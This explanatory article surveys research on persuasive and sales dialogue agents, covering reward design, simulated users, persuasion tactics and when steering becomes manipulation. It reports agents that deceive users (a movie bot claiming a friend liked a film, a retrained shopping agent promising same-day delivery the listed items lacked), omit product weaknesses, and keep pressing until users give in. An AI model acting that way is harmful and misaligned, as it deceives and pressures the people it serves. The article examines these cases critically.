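# Persuasive and sales-oriented dialogue agents: how they steer users and when that is manipulation

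## What a persuasive dialogue agent is

A persuasive dialogue agent is a conversational computer program meant to lead its user to a decision or action that its operator has chosen in advance, such as buying a particular camera or donating to a particular charity. The operator is the business or person who deploys the agent.

In *Learning Conversational Systems that Interleave Task and Non-Task Content* (2017), Yu, Black and Rudnicky describe one such program, which they set to promote the film *Captain America: Civil War*. It opened a chat with a crowd worker (a person who does small online tasks for pay) by saying that it really liked movies and proposing to talk about them. The user liked movies too, so the program asked whether they preferred superhero movies or Disney movies. When the user chose superhero movies, the program replied, "My favorite superhero is Captain America." The researchers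 wrote that line to lead users towards the film, although it reads as small talk.

### Three kinds of dialogue system

Researchers have usually divided dialogue systems into two families. A task-oriented system helps users reach a goal they already have, such as booking a flight. Traditionally, it has a list of "slots", the pieces of information the task requires, and asks questions such as "Which city are you flying to?" until every slot is filled. An open-domain system offers chat for its own sake, as company, entertainment or language practice. *Neural Approaches to Conversational AI* (Gao, Galley and Li, 2018) reports that task-oriented systems are usually judged by how often they complete the task and in how few turns, and chat systems by how many turns the user stays. Microsoft's XiaoIce did very well by the second measure, and attracted more than 660 million users between its release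 in 2014 and the time of the survey.

*Social Influence Dialogue Systems* (Chawla, Shi and colleagues, 2022) proposes a separate category for persuasive agents, based on whose goal the conversation serves. Both sides work towards the same end in task-oriented dialogue, but in persuasive dialogue the system goal (what the agent's makers built it to bring about) and the user goal (what the user wants from the conversation) can differ or even conflict. The paper gives the example of a program that persuades a reluctant person to exercise. The program has a definite task, but the user did not set it and may not want it done. It also makes small talk and shows empathy, though not for their own sake. Chawla and colleagues accept that the category overlaps with task-oriented and chat systems, since persuasion also involves tasks and chat.

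Two parties' goals can differ without conflicting. Hiraoka, Neubig and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluation of a Fully Automatic Cooperative Persuasive Dialogue System*, illustrate this with a customer who wants a product that suits their taste and a seller who wants a sale, ideally of something with a higher profit margin. One purchase can satisfy both, but it can also satisfy only the seller.

### Persuasion, recommendation and negotiation

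*Persuasion for Good* (Wang et al., 2019) describes persuasion as using conversation and messages to change a specific person's attitude or behaviour. The persuader tries to bring about the change, and the persuadee decides whether to make it.

Recommendation looks much the same to the user, but a persuasive agent has its target before the user speaks. Chawla and colleagues note that when people recommend films to each other, they draw on facts and their own experience and don't guide the conversation towards one film in particular. If the other person turns out to dislike superheroes, a recommender can suggest a different film, while a persuader with one superhero film to promote has to get past the objection. One user told the movie program that he or she had not seen the Captain America film, added "I am not a stupid teenager or a stupid robot", and left. The program's sales lines all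 led to that film, so it could not suggest another.

A single sentence isn't enough to show this difference, because "you might enjoy this book" could come from either. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) gave shoppers the same chat window with two different sets of instructions behind it. In one version, the program listed certain sponsored books first but kept their ordinary descriptions. (A sponsored product is one that the agent or shop is set to favour for reasons unrelated to the user's needs.) In the other, it also had instructions to nudge shoppers towards those books.

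In negotiation, unlike persuasion, both sides have demands and both may change their positions. For example, a buyer with a private target price haggles with a seller over a listed price until they agree on a figure. In *Seamlessly Integrating Factual Information and Social Content with Persuasive Dialogue*, Chen, Shi and colleagues (2022) write that negotiation aims at consensus, while persuasion aims at a one-sided change, a win for the persuader.

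Some papers relate persuasion and negotiation differently. *Let's Negotiate!* (Zhan, Wang and colleagues, 2022) defines negotiation as a search for solutions acceptable to both parties, but classifies conversations that ask for a charity donation as a win-lose kind of negotiation. *Reinforcement Learning of Cooperative Persuasive Dialogue Policies using Framing* (Hiraoka, Neubig and colleagues, 2014) treats negotiation as persuasion in which the user is also trying to persuade the system. For shop agents, Chen and colleagues' distinction is more useful, because the operator's position is often not open to change. *Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) describes a commercial sales agent, Javo, whose training includes examples that teach it not to offer discounts outside the shop's policy, so customers can refuse an offer but have little to bargain over.

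### Hand-written rules

Designers of the early agents wrote the sales strategy themselves. In *Relational Agents*, Bickmore and Cassell describe REA, a life-sized animated estate agent they built at the MIT Media Lab around 2000. Its planning software tracked REA's closeness to the user as a number, which small talk raised. Each topic had a minimum closeness that REA had to reach before bringing it up. The minimum was higher for money than for bedrooms, because money is a delicate subject between strangers. So in a sample conversation REA asks about location, bedrooms, the subway and bathrooms, then remarks that Boston has become more expensive, and only then asks "what can you afford?" When the designers lowered the closeness requirement, the small talk disappeared and the question about money came second.

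After many of the small-talk lines, the software registered only that the user had answered, and moved on regardless of what they said.

### Policies, rewards and simulated users

A policy is the rule, written or learned, by which an agent picks its next move from the conversation so far. REA's was written. To get a learned one, researchers turned to reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and error. At each turn the program takes in the state of the conversation, chooses an action (a question, say, or a piece of praise for a product) and receives a reward, a number that the training tries to make as large as possible over the whole conversation. Later rewards count for less than immediate ones. If r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on are the rewards at successive turns, the quantity to maximise is

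r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. Hiraoka and colleagues set it at 0.9 for an agent that sold cameras. At that value a reward ten turns away still counts for about a third of one that comes at once. A policy can therefore learn to spend several turns on chat that earns nothing, provided the chat makes a later payoff likely enough.

The designers of an agent decide what it learns by choosing its reward, which need not include making a sale. For the movie program, Yu and colleagues rewarded appropriate replies, staying on one topic, varied vocabulary and longer conversations. The policy chose between hand-written promotional lines and ordinary chat. The researchers called a conversation a success if the user had received all the promotional lines. In tests with 150 people, the version with small talk succeeded 78% of the time, compared with 23% for a version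 without it. The test didn't measure ticket sales, but it shows that small talk kept people in the conversation long enough to hear the pitch.

Learning of this kind takes thousands of conversations, more than researchers can easily collect from people, so they train and test agents with a user simulator, a program that plays the user. Yu and colleagues used an older rule-based chatbot called A.L.I.C.E., and their best policy needed 8,000 conversations with it to become stable. Hiraoka and colleagues trained the camera-selling agent for up to 10,000 dialogues with a statistical model of customers derived from recordings of human sales talk.

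An agent that does well with a simulator may do badly with people. Hiraoka and colleagues trained one policy that could not use emotionally charged descriptions of the cameras. It performed fairly well with the simulated customer, but with real people it scored about the same as a program that chose its moves at random. The simulated customers were also easier to satisfy and harder to persuade than the real ones.

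Better language models have not removed the difficulty. In *Sell More, Play Less*, a benchmark for selling skill, Su and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on more than 8,000 dialogues by crowd workers to play the customer, because general-purpose models speak too formally in that role and confuse it with the seller's. Even so, Tannenbaum points out that sales agents' scores in the English half of the benchmark correlate at only 0.24 (1 would be perfect agreement) between two customer simulators. Which agent sells best therefore depends largely on which program plays the customer.

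### Wizard-of-Oz tests

A Wizard-of-Oz test lets real users try a dialogue system before the technology is complete. A hidden human, the wizard, runs part of the system while the participant talks to what appears to be a machine. Hiraoka and colleagues tested their camera-selling agent this way, with 13 people as customers and a partition between them and the wizard. The customer spoke into a microphone, and the wizard listened and entered the type of utterance, such as a question or an answer. The policy used that label to choose the next move, and the system retrieved the six closest sentences from a database of real sales talk. The wizard picked one, corrected it if it was hard to understand, and passed it to a speech synthesiser.

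The learned policy chose the strategy, but a human "wizard" listened to the user and helped word the replies. A year later, Hiraoka and colleagues acknowledged that results from such a test depend heavily on the wizard's ability and may make the system look more effective than it is. When they replaced the wizard with software in a version that used typed text, the learned policy still outperformed the simpler ones.

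A hidden human operator also controlled REA when Bickmore and Cassell tested it. Eighteen people used it to look for a flat, some with small talk and some without, and at the end it showed each of them one that cost 50% more than they had said they could afford. Small talk made no significant difference to how much they would pay, and it raised trust only among extroverts. With so few participants, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect on price, so it is weak evidence that small talk doesn't lead people to pay more.

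### Language models and the system prompt

Hand-written strategies are hard to extend beyond the one product they were written for. Chiu, Li and colleagues (2022) make this criticism of the movie program in *SalesBot*, a collection of machine-generated sales conversations. Neural language models, which compose their own sentences after training on large amounts of text, offered a possible solution, but the early ones did not reliably stick to a strategy, though they were fluent. Chen and colleagues addressed this by dividing the work in a program that asked for charity donations. One part answered the user's questions and comments, and another added the next item from a fixed agenda, which ran from a greeting through various appeals to the request for money. Every reply could therefore respond to the user and still advance the agenda.

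Chang and Chen (2024), in *Injecting Salesperson's Dialogue Strategies in Large Language Models with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, built the strategy into a large language model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on examples of a particular task. The model checks each message for an open or implied sign of something the user might want. If it finds one, it steers the conversation in that direction; otherwise, it keeps chatting. *Exploring Personality-Aware Interactions in Salesperson Dialogue Agents* (2025) describes a 2023 system that could draw on a product catalogue and buying guides. That system came close to professional salespeople in fluency and informativeness but recommended products less accurately.

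The general-purpose models of 2026 need no special training to act as persuasive agents. The operator writes what it wants in the system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives before the conversation starts and that the user normally does not see. Salvi and colleagues used instructions alone to make five models from five companies act as booksellers, and found no significant difference in how well the models persuaded.

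Some operators still train their own models. To make Javo, Tannenbaum took a freely available model and trained it on 4.6 million commercial conversations. Part of the training used pairs of sellers' replies from similar points in a conversation. In each pair, the customer had moved towards a purchase after one reply and had stalled or left after the other, and the model learned to prefer the first. These pairs serve much the same purpose as a reward, but they come from records of past customers rather than from a simulated customer.

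Over these 25 years, the sales goal has become much easier to set and change. In REA, it was part of the settings of a planner that only its designers could adjust. In the learned agents, it depended on a reward and thousands of practice conversations. An operator can now change it by rewriting a paragraph of plain English.

### Why it matters now

Language models are expensive to run, and their use has grown faster than the income from them. Salvi and colleagues observe that this makes advertising and paid placement attractive to providers. According to figures they cite, 30 to 45 percent of American consumers already use generative AI to research and compare products, and about 23 percent made a purchase with its help in December 2025. Between May and September 2026, Tannenbaum ran a trial of sales agents on 100 live websites with 14.8 million visitors.

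None of this is sinister in itself. A good shop assistant also chats, asks what the customer needs and hopes for a sale, and plenty of customers are glad of the help. The movie program did some of the same things when it asked which films the user liked. But Yu and colleagues also wrote it a line saying that a friend had just seen the new Captain America film and thought it much better than the last. A shop assistant could say that truthfully, whereas the program could not, because it had no friends. What separates a helpful salesperson from a manipulator when the salesperson is a machine?

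## The agent's goal and what counts as success

How a sales agent steers users, and whether that is manipulation, depends partly on what its developers count as success. A shop assistant who lets a customer leave without buying anything, because nothing in the shop suits them, has lost a sale but may still have done the job well. With a trained agent, the developers write the formula that measures how well it did the job.

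A sales agent's success can be measured against two goals, the system's and the user's. The system goal is usually easy to state, such as getting the customer to buy a particular camera. The user goal is harder to state because people want different things from a salesperson. Some want a recommendation, while others only want answers to their questions. Hiraoka and colleagues, who built a camera-selling agent, therefore asked customers how satisfied they were and let each of them decide what that meant, instead of defining the user goal in advance.

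### Selfish and cooperative persuaders

Hiraoka and colleagues call a persuasive system selfish if its reward stresses only the system's goal, and cooperative if its reward stresses both the system's goal and the user's. The difference lies in the training, so a selfish agent and a cooperative one could still sell the same camera in the same words. A year later, they adopted a stricter definition, under which a cooperative persuader must achieve both goals, meaning that the customer buys the chosen product and is satisfied.

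Georgila (2013) uses "cooperative" differently in *Reinforcement Learning of Two-Issue Negotiation Dialogue Policies*, writing that a cooperative policy should be rewarded for accepting the other side's proposals. By that standard, an agent that cannot accept any choice but camera A is not cooperative.

### Thirty-four conversations about cameras

*Construction and Analysis of a Persuasive Dialogue Corpus* (Hiraoka, Neubig and colleagues, 2016) describes the recordings of people that the agent learned from. Three salespeople with experience in appliance shops talked to 19 customers in 34 role-played conversations, about 340 minutes in all. Before each conversation, the customer looked through a catalogue of five cameras, chose a favourite and named the feature that mattered most, such as price. The researchers did not tell the salespeople about these choices, and instructed them to sell camera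 A in every conversation, whatever the customer preferred. Customers could end the conversation when they liked, and could buy a camera, decline or put off the decision.

In the researchers' scoring, a sales conversation succeeds only if the customer buys camera A. One customer wanted a camera for travelling and for taking pictures at a tennis club. The salesperson recommended A for its resolution, while admitting that its zoom was not strong. The customer found A a little expensive and thought camera B was better on price. The salesperson agreed that B was reasonably priced but said it performed less well than A. By the end, the customer was interested in A but wanted to go home, compare some pictures and think a little more. The conversation counts as a failure, even though the customer's decision to wait seems sensible.

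About 30% of the salespeople's utterances used framing, meaning they described a camera in emotionally charged words, either positive or negative. For example, one salesperson said camera A performed like a single-lens camera but fitted in a pocket. Framing was a particularly good predictor of whether the salesperson persuaded the customer. Satisfaction depended more on the general kinds of move the salesperson made, such as asking questions.

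### What the reward pays for

Hiraoka and colleagues turned these recordings into a reward with three parts:

r = (satisfaction + persuasion success + naturalness) / 3

Satisfaction is rated from 1 (not satisfied) to 5 (satisfied), then rescaled to run from 0 to 1, so a neutral customer counts as 0.5. Persuasion success is 1 if the customer chooses camera A and 0 otherwise. Naturalness is the probability, estimated from the recordings, that the latest pair of moves would follow the pair before it.

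Suppose that naturalness stays at 0.1, a figure chosen only for illustration. The formula then gives these rewards:

| Customer's satisfaction | Buys camera A | Does not buy camera A |
|---|---|---|
| Fully satisfied | 0.70 | 0.37 |
| Neutral | 0.53 | 0.20 |
| Fully dissatisfied | 0.37 | 0.03 |

The agent scores (0.5 + 1 + 0.1)/3, or 0.53, for selling camera A to a neutral customer. If a fully satisfied customer doesn't buy camera A, it scores (1 + 0 + 0.1)/3, or 0.37, even if the customer came in for camera B and bought it. The agent gets the same score, (0 + 1 + 0.1)/3, when a fully dissatisfied customer buys camera A.

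In the table, one step on the five-point satisfaction scale is worth 0.25 before the division by three, and a sale is worth 1. A pushy remark that lowers satisfaction by one step therefore raises the agent's expected score if it increases the chance of a sale by more than 25 percentage points. "Cooperative" here means only that the agent loses points for annoying the customer, not that it helps the customer choose a camera. A large enough gain in sales will always make up for the lost points.

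In training, even that protection was weaker than it looks. The simulated customer couldn't fill in a questionnaire, so a statistical model estimated satisfaction from the conversation. It used only the two features found to help its predictions: how often the agent asked questions and how often it committed itself to something, as in an offer or a promise. An agent could therefore raise its satisfaction score by asking questions and ignoring the answers. The camera feature that mattered most to the customer was also part of the calculation, but it was used to predict the sale rather than satisfaction. If the agent had convinced the customer that a camera offered that feature, the model revised its estimate of whether the customer would buy camera A.

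The researchers rewarded the agent at every turn, because it learned more slowly and performed worse when they rewarded it only at the end. None of the reward's three parts can be negative, so an extra turn never lowers the total reward.

Hiraoka and colleagues wrote in 2015 that they had weighted the parts equally by default, because they had no evidence for ranking one above another. But naturalness varied so little that it had little effect on the first agent's behavior. So they measured how much each part varied over 60,000 turns of random simulated conversation, and rescaled the parts to have the same spread. How much a sale counted relative to a satisfied customer then depended on how much each varied in those conversations, which has no obvious connection with what a customer would think fair.

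Designers could also multiply the parts of the reward. *ShopSimulator* (2026), a test environment for shopping agents, compares a reward that averages how well a purchase meets the shopper's requirements with a stricter one that drops sharply if the purchase misses any of them. If the camera agent's reward were satisfaction multiplied by persuasion success, the agent would earn nothing for a sale to a fully dissatisfied customer. That fits the 2015 definition of a cooperative persuader better than an average does. But the agent would also earn nothing for any conversation without a sale, however satisfied the customer. If designers want satisfying a customer without a sale to earn more than selling to a dissatisfied one, they can keep the sum and give satisfaction a larger weight than the sale.

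### The test with thirteen customers

In the Wizard-of-Oz test, 10 men and 3 women each held four conversations in random order, one for each way of choosing the moves: a learned policy that could use framing, a policy learned without framing, random choice, and a human. The human was the paper's first author, who had no formal sales experience but had spent about a year analysing camera sales talk.

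The policy with framing scored about as high as the human and higher than the other two. The policy without framing fell short mainly in persuasion, as its customers chose camera A much less often than the simulated customers had. When 13 users tested a later version without a wizard, framing still scored higher, although they judged only about 77% of the system's replies to be correct.

These were small role-playing tests in which nobody spent money, and each person heard the case for the same camera four times. Neither test included a selfish agent. The results show that emotionally charged descriptions helped to sell camera A, but not whether the satisfaction term made the agent treat customers better.

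In a sample conversation using the learned policy, the agent asked whether the customer wanted to photograph things far away or near, and then praised camera B for its 20x zoom. When the customer said that B sounded good, the agent agreed that B was popular for its zoom, then said, "But, A has extremely good performance." It described A as having almost the same parts as a single-lens camera at a more reasonable price.

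The researchers had seen the same thing in the recordings, where salespeople who also recommended camera B were more likely to succeed with camera A. The agent's list of moves may have encouraged it too. Of 99 possible combinations of framing and dialogue move, the researchers kept only the 13 that salespeople used often enough. These allowed the agent to praise A, B or E and to criticise A, but not to criticise B, so it could win a customer over from B only by making A sound better.

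Praising a rival product can be a sign of honesty, and B's zoom was a real advantage. But praise can also win trust that the seller then uses to sell the product it wanted to sell all along. The human salesperson mentioned that A's zoom is weak, but the agent doesn't in the published extract. Whether such an omission is manipulation depends on which account of manipulation one accepts, but the agent's reward is the same whether or not it counts as manipulation.

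### Newer agents, simpler goals

More recent sales agents use language much better and, in some cases, have a simpler reward. In *Learning to Sell*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to bargain with several simulated buyers at once over similar products. Its reward is the seller's profit on the items sold, divided by the profit from selling everything at list price. A conversation with no sale earns 0, and breaking a rule, for instance by quoting a price below cost, earns −1. The buyers' satisfaction does not affect the reward, so this is a selfish agent in Hiraoka and colleagues' terms. It matched or beat much larger general-purpose models at earning profit for the seller.

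In one of its conversations, a buyer offered $40 for the cheapest of three video recorders, which had cost the seller $42.07. The agent refused and quoted prices for the two more expensive ones. The buyer offered $140 for one of them, which had cost the seller $55.99, and the agent accepted. The sale added about 0.30 to the agent's reward. The buyer gained $7.60, since the simulation had set that recorder's value to this buyer at $147.60. With the cheapest recorder, the buyer could have gained at most $3.59 without a loss to the seller.

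So a selfish agent can leave its customer better off. In this market, though, each recorder has a fixed value to each buyer, so the agent can find out what a buyer would pay but can't make the buyer want a recorder more. Real customers do change their minds about what a product is worth to them, and a persuader's job is to make that happen.

Other developers treat the two goals as one. In *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents*, Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026) trained a new model on conversations from Jingyan, a shopping agent on the Chinese retail site JD.com. For the first stage, they kept 7,001 sessions, all of which had ended in a purchase. They rewarded the model more for ranking the purchased product higher, reasoning that a purchase directly reflects whether the agent met the user's needs. By this measure the method worked. In test sessions, the model ranked the purchased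 product first 41% of the time, compared with 27% before training.

A purchase is better evidence of what someone wanted than a researcher's guess. But people return or regret some purchases, and purchase data leaves out shoppers who rightly decide to buy nothing.

The second stage of training did include failed conversations. A language model sorted users' reactions into types, such as criticizing a recommendation or comparing products. If a user changed the subject or abandoned the search, the researchers discarded the exchange because they thought it revealed little about how good the recommendation was. In other cases, when a user left without comment, they took this to mean that the user had rejected the products on offer, and they trained the agent to give a better reply.

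One user asked for men's outfits that could arrive that day. The agent listed sets marked for next-day delivery, and the user left without replying. The retrained model's reply promised same-day delivery and named two of the brands whose sets the first reply had marked for the next day. Another language model, used as a judge, found that this resolved the complaint, but it assessed only the text, not whether anything was delivered. None of the feedback types was meant for a shopper who has heard enough and doesn't want to buy.

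### A robot that won't take no for an answer

In *Dialogue Scenario Collection of Persuasive Dialogue with Emotional Expressions via Crowdsourcing*, Yoshino, Ishikawa and colleagues (2018) went further and left unsuccessful conversations out altogether. They asked crowd workers to invent conversations between a man called John and a robot that lives with him and tries to improve his habits. The robot urges him to clean his room, finish his meals, go to bed early, stop playing a game or take some exercise. The researchers collected 200 dialogues for each of these five scenarios, 1,000 in total. (The papers on SalesBot give the figure as 200, which is the number for a single scenario.)

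The instructions require a conversation of more than 20 utterances in which John ignores the robot's advice even when it gives reasons, so the robot turns to anger, sadness and happiness. John must accept the advice in the end.

In one example, the robot suggests cleaning the room, and John says it's a bother. The robot points out trash on the floor, and John promises to clean later. The robot then complains angrily that he always says that and never does anything. When it offers its support, whatever he decides, John gives in.

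Other crowd workers rated each of John's lines from 1 (a refusal) to 5 (an acceptance). About 23% were refusals, 26% were possible refusals, and 10% were clear acceptances. Refusals are therefore common in the data, but everyone who refuses accepts by the end.

Yoshino and colleagues built an agent from these dialogues. At each turn, it estimates from the user's words how far they accept the suggestion. It is designed to tend towards anger or sadness when acceptance is low, and happiness or contentment when it is high. It then searches the dialogues for user lines that resemble the latest message, and scores the reply that followed each one by multiplying the similarity of the lines by the probability of the reply's emotion. It gives the reply with the highest score. A firm refusal can change the agent's tone, but the agent continues until the user accepts or 20 turns have passed. Reaching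 20 turns without acceptance counts as a failure.

The researchers had 92 people talk to both the agent and a version that used only neutral replies. Emotional expression brought no significant gain. On a five-point scale, the emotional version scored 3.52 for persuasiveness and 3.58 for kindness, compared with 3.60 and 3.51 for the neutral one. These ratings of how the conversation felt don't show whether anyone cleaned a room. They also don't show how people felt about the agent's persistence, because both versions carried on until the user agreed or the turns ran out.

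### What an agent can learn from a refusal

If every refusal in the training data turns into an acceptance, the data contains no example of a refusal that the persuader should have respected. An agent trained on it can learn which replies tend to follow a "no", but not which refusals are final. A statistical model fitted to these 1,000 dialogues would estimate that 100% of refusals give way to a yes. The camera recordings are better in this respect because real customers could decline, although the reward counted each refusal as a failure to sell.

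An experiment in selling earphones suggests that leaving out failures may not even be good for sales. *User Willingness-aware Sales Talk Dataset* (Hentona, Baba and colleagues, 2024) reports the experiment, in which five people with sales experience posed as an AI assistant on a shopping page. They talked to 109 people, who could leave at any time and did not have to buy. Afterwards, the customers marked whether each of the seller's lines had made them more or less willing to keep talking, to give information and to accept what the seller wanted. The researchers counted a conversation as a success if the customer's intention to buy rose on a seven-point scale, which happened in 63 of the 109 conversations.

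They then trained versions of the language model GPT-3.5 on these conversations and tested them with 48 new customers. The version trained only on the 63 successes raised the intention to buy in 23% of its conversations. A version trained on all 109 conversations, with the customers' marks attached, did so in 33%. When the researchers also had it aim first for willingness to talk, then for information and finally for the sale, the figure rose to 44%. GPT-4o, a stronger model with no special training, reached 58%.

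The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the failures, because the better versions also learned from more conversations and from the customers' marks. But the marks suggest that it helps to know what puts people off. Positive marks had almost no connection with a rise in customers' intention to buy, while conversations with more negative marks tended to end with a smaller rise, or a fall.

A seller can study refusals closely only to sell more, and can give up on a customer for the same reason. Manzoor, Ascarza and Netzer (2025), in *Learning When to Quit in Sales Conversations*, studied 11,627 sales calls by human staff at a European telecommunications firm. They trained a language model to monitor calls without speaking and decide when the salesperson should end the call. In its most aggressive setting, it cut the time spent on failed calls by 54% and kept nearly all the sales. The salespeople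 tended to wait for a plain "no me interesa" ("I'm not interested"), while the model detected subtler signs earlier.

Here a machine does learn to take no for an answer, and often before anyone has said it. Its reason is the salesperson's time. In simplified form, the rule is to quit when

V < c

where V is the expected value of carrying on and c is the cost of waiting a little longer, which the firm can set at what the salesperson would expect to earn in that time on another call. A chatbot can talk to thousands of people at once, so one more minute with a reluctant customer costs it almost nothing. With c at zero the rule never tells the agent to stop, because V can't fall below zero while the agent is free to quit later. If a chatbot is to stop when a customer refuses, its designers have to put the customer's annoyance, or the refusal itself, into the calculation.

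### When the goal is good for the user

The household robot is a harder case than the camera seller because only John benefits when he goes to bed early. People often refuse things that they would later be glad to have done, and a friend who gives up at the first "I'll do it later" isn't much help. John may also have agreed to some nagging by living with a robot whose purpose is to improve his habits. If he set the goals himself and can switch the robot off, the system goal is his own, and the conflict is between that goal and what he wants at the moment.

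These are good reasons for some persistence, but none of them is built into the software. Yoshino and colleagues' agent stops when the user accepts or after 20 turns, whether the subject is sleep, exercise or an unfinished lunch. If its database contained dialogues about cameras, it would sell cameras by the same rule. The designers believed the goal was good, but the agent can't check whether it is good for a particular person at a particular time.

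One user in the test said they would clean up later. The agent replied cheerfully that a clean room would let them invite friends. The user answered, "I don't have any friends..." A human friend would probably have dropped the subject at that point. The agent's only measure of the reply was an acceptance estimate of 0.84, lower than the score for a plain refusal on the five-point scale.

Asai, Yoshino and colleagues (2020), in *Emotional Speech Corpus for Persuasive Dialogue System*, gave the robot a wider range of emotions. They had crowd workers rewrite its lines about exercise in angry, sad and happy versions, and a student voice actor recorded 4,280 of the lines. In one angry version, the robot tells a user who is too tired to jog that "Less exercise makes you obese." In a sad one, it asks whether the user doesn't mind getting fatter. Most listeners recognised the intended emotion in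 88.5% of the recordings they heard, compared with 44.5% of the written lines. This test didn't measure whether the emotion persuaded people or did them any good. Such a line could harm a user who is ill or has an eating disorder, even if exercise is healthy in general.

Persistence also makes the agent's success harder to interpret. If saying yes is the quickest way to end a conversation, some people will say yes for that reason. John's "OK" gets the top score for acceptance whether he then cleans the room or goes back to his game.

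A good goal justifies raising a subject, and perhaps raising it again another day, but it doesn't justify a rule that ends the conversation only when the user agrees or 20 turns have passed. Yoshino and colleagues could have written a better rule without new technology, because their agent already estimated at every turn how firmly the user was refusing. The agent used that estimate to choose the tone of its next attempt, and could also have used it to decide when to stop.

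## Persuasion tactics and fitting them to the person

When a user refused, Yoshino and colleagues' household robot expressed a different emotion and tried again. Most later agents change the argument instead, choosing from a list of persuasion tactics such as appealing to emotion or making a small request before a larger one. Some also estimate what sort of person the user is and pick the tactic expected to work best on that sort of person.

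A true statement can be a persuasion tactic, and its wording doesn't always show whether it is one. A fundraiser who says that a donation comes straight out of the donor's pay may be answering a question, or may be volunteering the fact because it makes giving sound easy. Someone who only wants to inform will mention what the listener asked about or needs to know, however it affects the decision, while a persuader chooses statements for their likely effect and leaves out those that would have the wrong one.

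### A thousand conversations about a charity

Much of the research on tactics uses one dataset, which *Persuasion for Good* introduced in 2019. The researchers recruited 1,285 crowd workers and recorded 1,017 typed conversations between pairs. They randomly assigned one person in each pair to be the persuader, who had to get the other, the persuadee, to donate part of their pay for the task to the charity Save the Children. The money was real, and either person could give any amount up to the whole payment.

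Before the conversation, everyone answered 62 questions about themselves, and the researchers turned the answers into 23 scores. Five covered the "Big Five" personality traits: extroversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, openness and neuroticism (a tendency to worry and feel bad). Six measured moral concerns such as care and respect for authority, ten measured values such as benevolence and tradition, and two measured how far the person decided by reasoning or by intuition. The persuaders then got tips on tactics, with sample sentences. The persuadees knew only that they would be talking about a charity. After at least ten turns, both privately entered how much they wanted to give.

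Four research assistants labelled the persuaders' sentences in 300 of the conversations. Of these 4,313 sentences, 2,576 used one of ten tactics.

| Tactic | What the persuader does | Example | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credibility appeal | Cites the charity's record or reputation | "the charity is highly rated" | 779 |
| Donation information | Explains how giving works | "Your donation will be directly deducted from your task payment." | 362 |
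| Logical appeal | Gives reasons and evidence that a donation helps | A donation could help many young children | 325 |
| Emotion appeal | Tries to arouse empathy, anger or guilt | "This should make you mad and want to help." | 237 |
| Self-modelling | Sets an example by offering to give | "I will match your donation." | 150 |
| Foot-in-the-door | Starts with a small request | "Even five cents can help save children's life." | 134 |
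| Personal story | Tells of someone's experience of giving or being helped | "I like to give a little money to charity each month." | 91 |
| Task-related inquiry | Asks for the persuadee's opinions or expectations | "What do you think of the charity?" | 180 |
| Source-related inquiry | Asks whether the persuadee knows the charity | "Have you heard of Save the Children?" | 167 |
| Personal-related inquiry | Asks about the persuadee's own life | "Do you have kids?" | 151 |

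Asking for the donation doesn't count as a tactic here, because every persuader had to do it. The labels also cover more than their definitions allow. Foot-in-the-door means getting someone to agree to a small request before making a larger one, but the sample sentences for it only stress how far a small sum goes. The line about five cents could also pass for a logical appeal, and the researchers' software sometimes mislabeled one tactic as the other.

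### Which tactics went with a donation

Of the persuadees, 545 (54%) donated, compared with 42% of the persuaders. To test whether the tactics affected donations, the researchers used logistic regression, which estimates how the chance of a yes-or-no outcome varies with several factors at once. Across 252 persuadees, only donation information had a statistically significant overall effect. Personal stories had a slightly larger estimated effect, but persuaders told so few that it could easily be due to chance.

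To explain the one clear result, the researchers suggest that practical instructions may make people more likely to give, or that people who have already decided to give may ask for the instructions. Most of this information came late in the conversations, which fits the second explanation. In the paper's sample conversation, the persuadee asks whether the money comes out of their bonus, and the persuader's "yes" counts as a use of the tactic. The one tactic with a clear link to donations may therefore often have been plain information given in answer to a question.

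Agreeable persuadees gave more often, as did those who cared strongly about the suffering of others. Some tactics seemed to suit some people better. Emotional appeals made no significant difference overall but were associated with more donations among extroverts. Personal questions were associated with more donations among people who scored higher on neuroticism and fewer among people who valued authority more.

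These matches between tactic and person are the basis for personalised persuasion, and they are weak. For the five personality traits and two decision styles alone, the researchers tested 70 pairings of a trait or style with a tactic. At the usual 5% significance threshold, three or four would pass by chance even if no tactic worked better on one type of person than another. The researchers warn against reading too much into the matches, yet in their conclusion they suggest asking open-minded people whether they know the charity, a pairing that didn't reach significance.

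Of the 236 persuadees in the labelled conversations who agreed to donate, 88 gave nothing, 22 gave less than they had said they would, and 7 gave more. (The paper reports the first two figures as 43% and 11%, but 88 and 22 out of 236 are 37% and 9%.) An agent that counts a "yes" in the chat as a success would be wrong about more than a third of these people.

*How Much Does Persuasion Strategy Matter?* (2026) later analyzed the whole dataset, using three language models to label all 10,600 of the persuaders' turns. Knowing which tactics a conversation contained barely helped predict who would donate, with a score between 0.011 and 0.016 on a scale from 0 (no help) to 1 (perfect prediction). The labels recorded only whether a tactic appeared at some point, so the order and combination of tactics could still matter.

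Guilt stood out in that analysis because it went with fewer donations. When persuaders never tried to induce guilt, 56% of persuadees donated. The figure was 46% when they tried it early in the conversation, 34% in the middle and 16% late. The paper treats this as guilt backfiring and advises charity agents to avoid it. But persuaders may well have turned to guilt only after other tactics had failed, in which case the refusal came first. The early cases are less open to that objection, but there were only 37 of them. Because these persuaders chose their tactics as they went along, researchers would have to assign tactics at random to separate cause from effect.

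### Training an agent to use the tactics

*Refine and Imitate* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2020) tested an agent built on this dataset with real people who could donate part of their pay. Its language model wrote ten candidate replies at each turn. Software removed any that repeated or contradicted something already said, and a second program picked from the rest. To train that program, one human expert spent three hours marking which candidates were acceptable in ten conversations.

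Each version of the agent talked to 50 people. When the expert's choices guided the agent, 72% of users donated and the average gift was $0.62. With the baseline language model, 50% donated and the average was $0.33. The researchers then added reinforcement learning, with the highest reward for replies a human persuader had written, a lower one for other replies that contained a tactic, and the lowest for repetition and contradiction. This version used slightly more tactics, but 61% of its users donated and the average gift was $0.53. Groups of 50 are too small to show that the extra training did harm, but the results give no sign that using more tactics raised more money.

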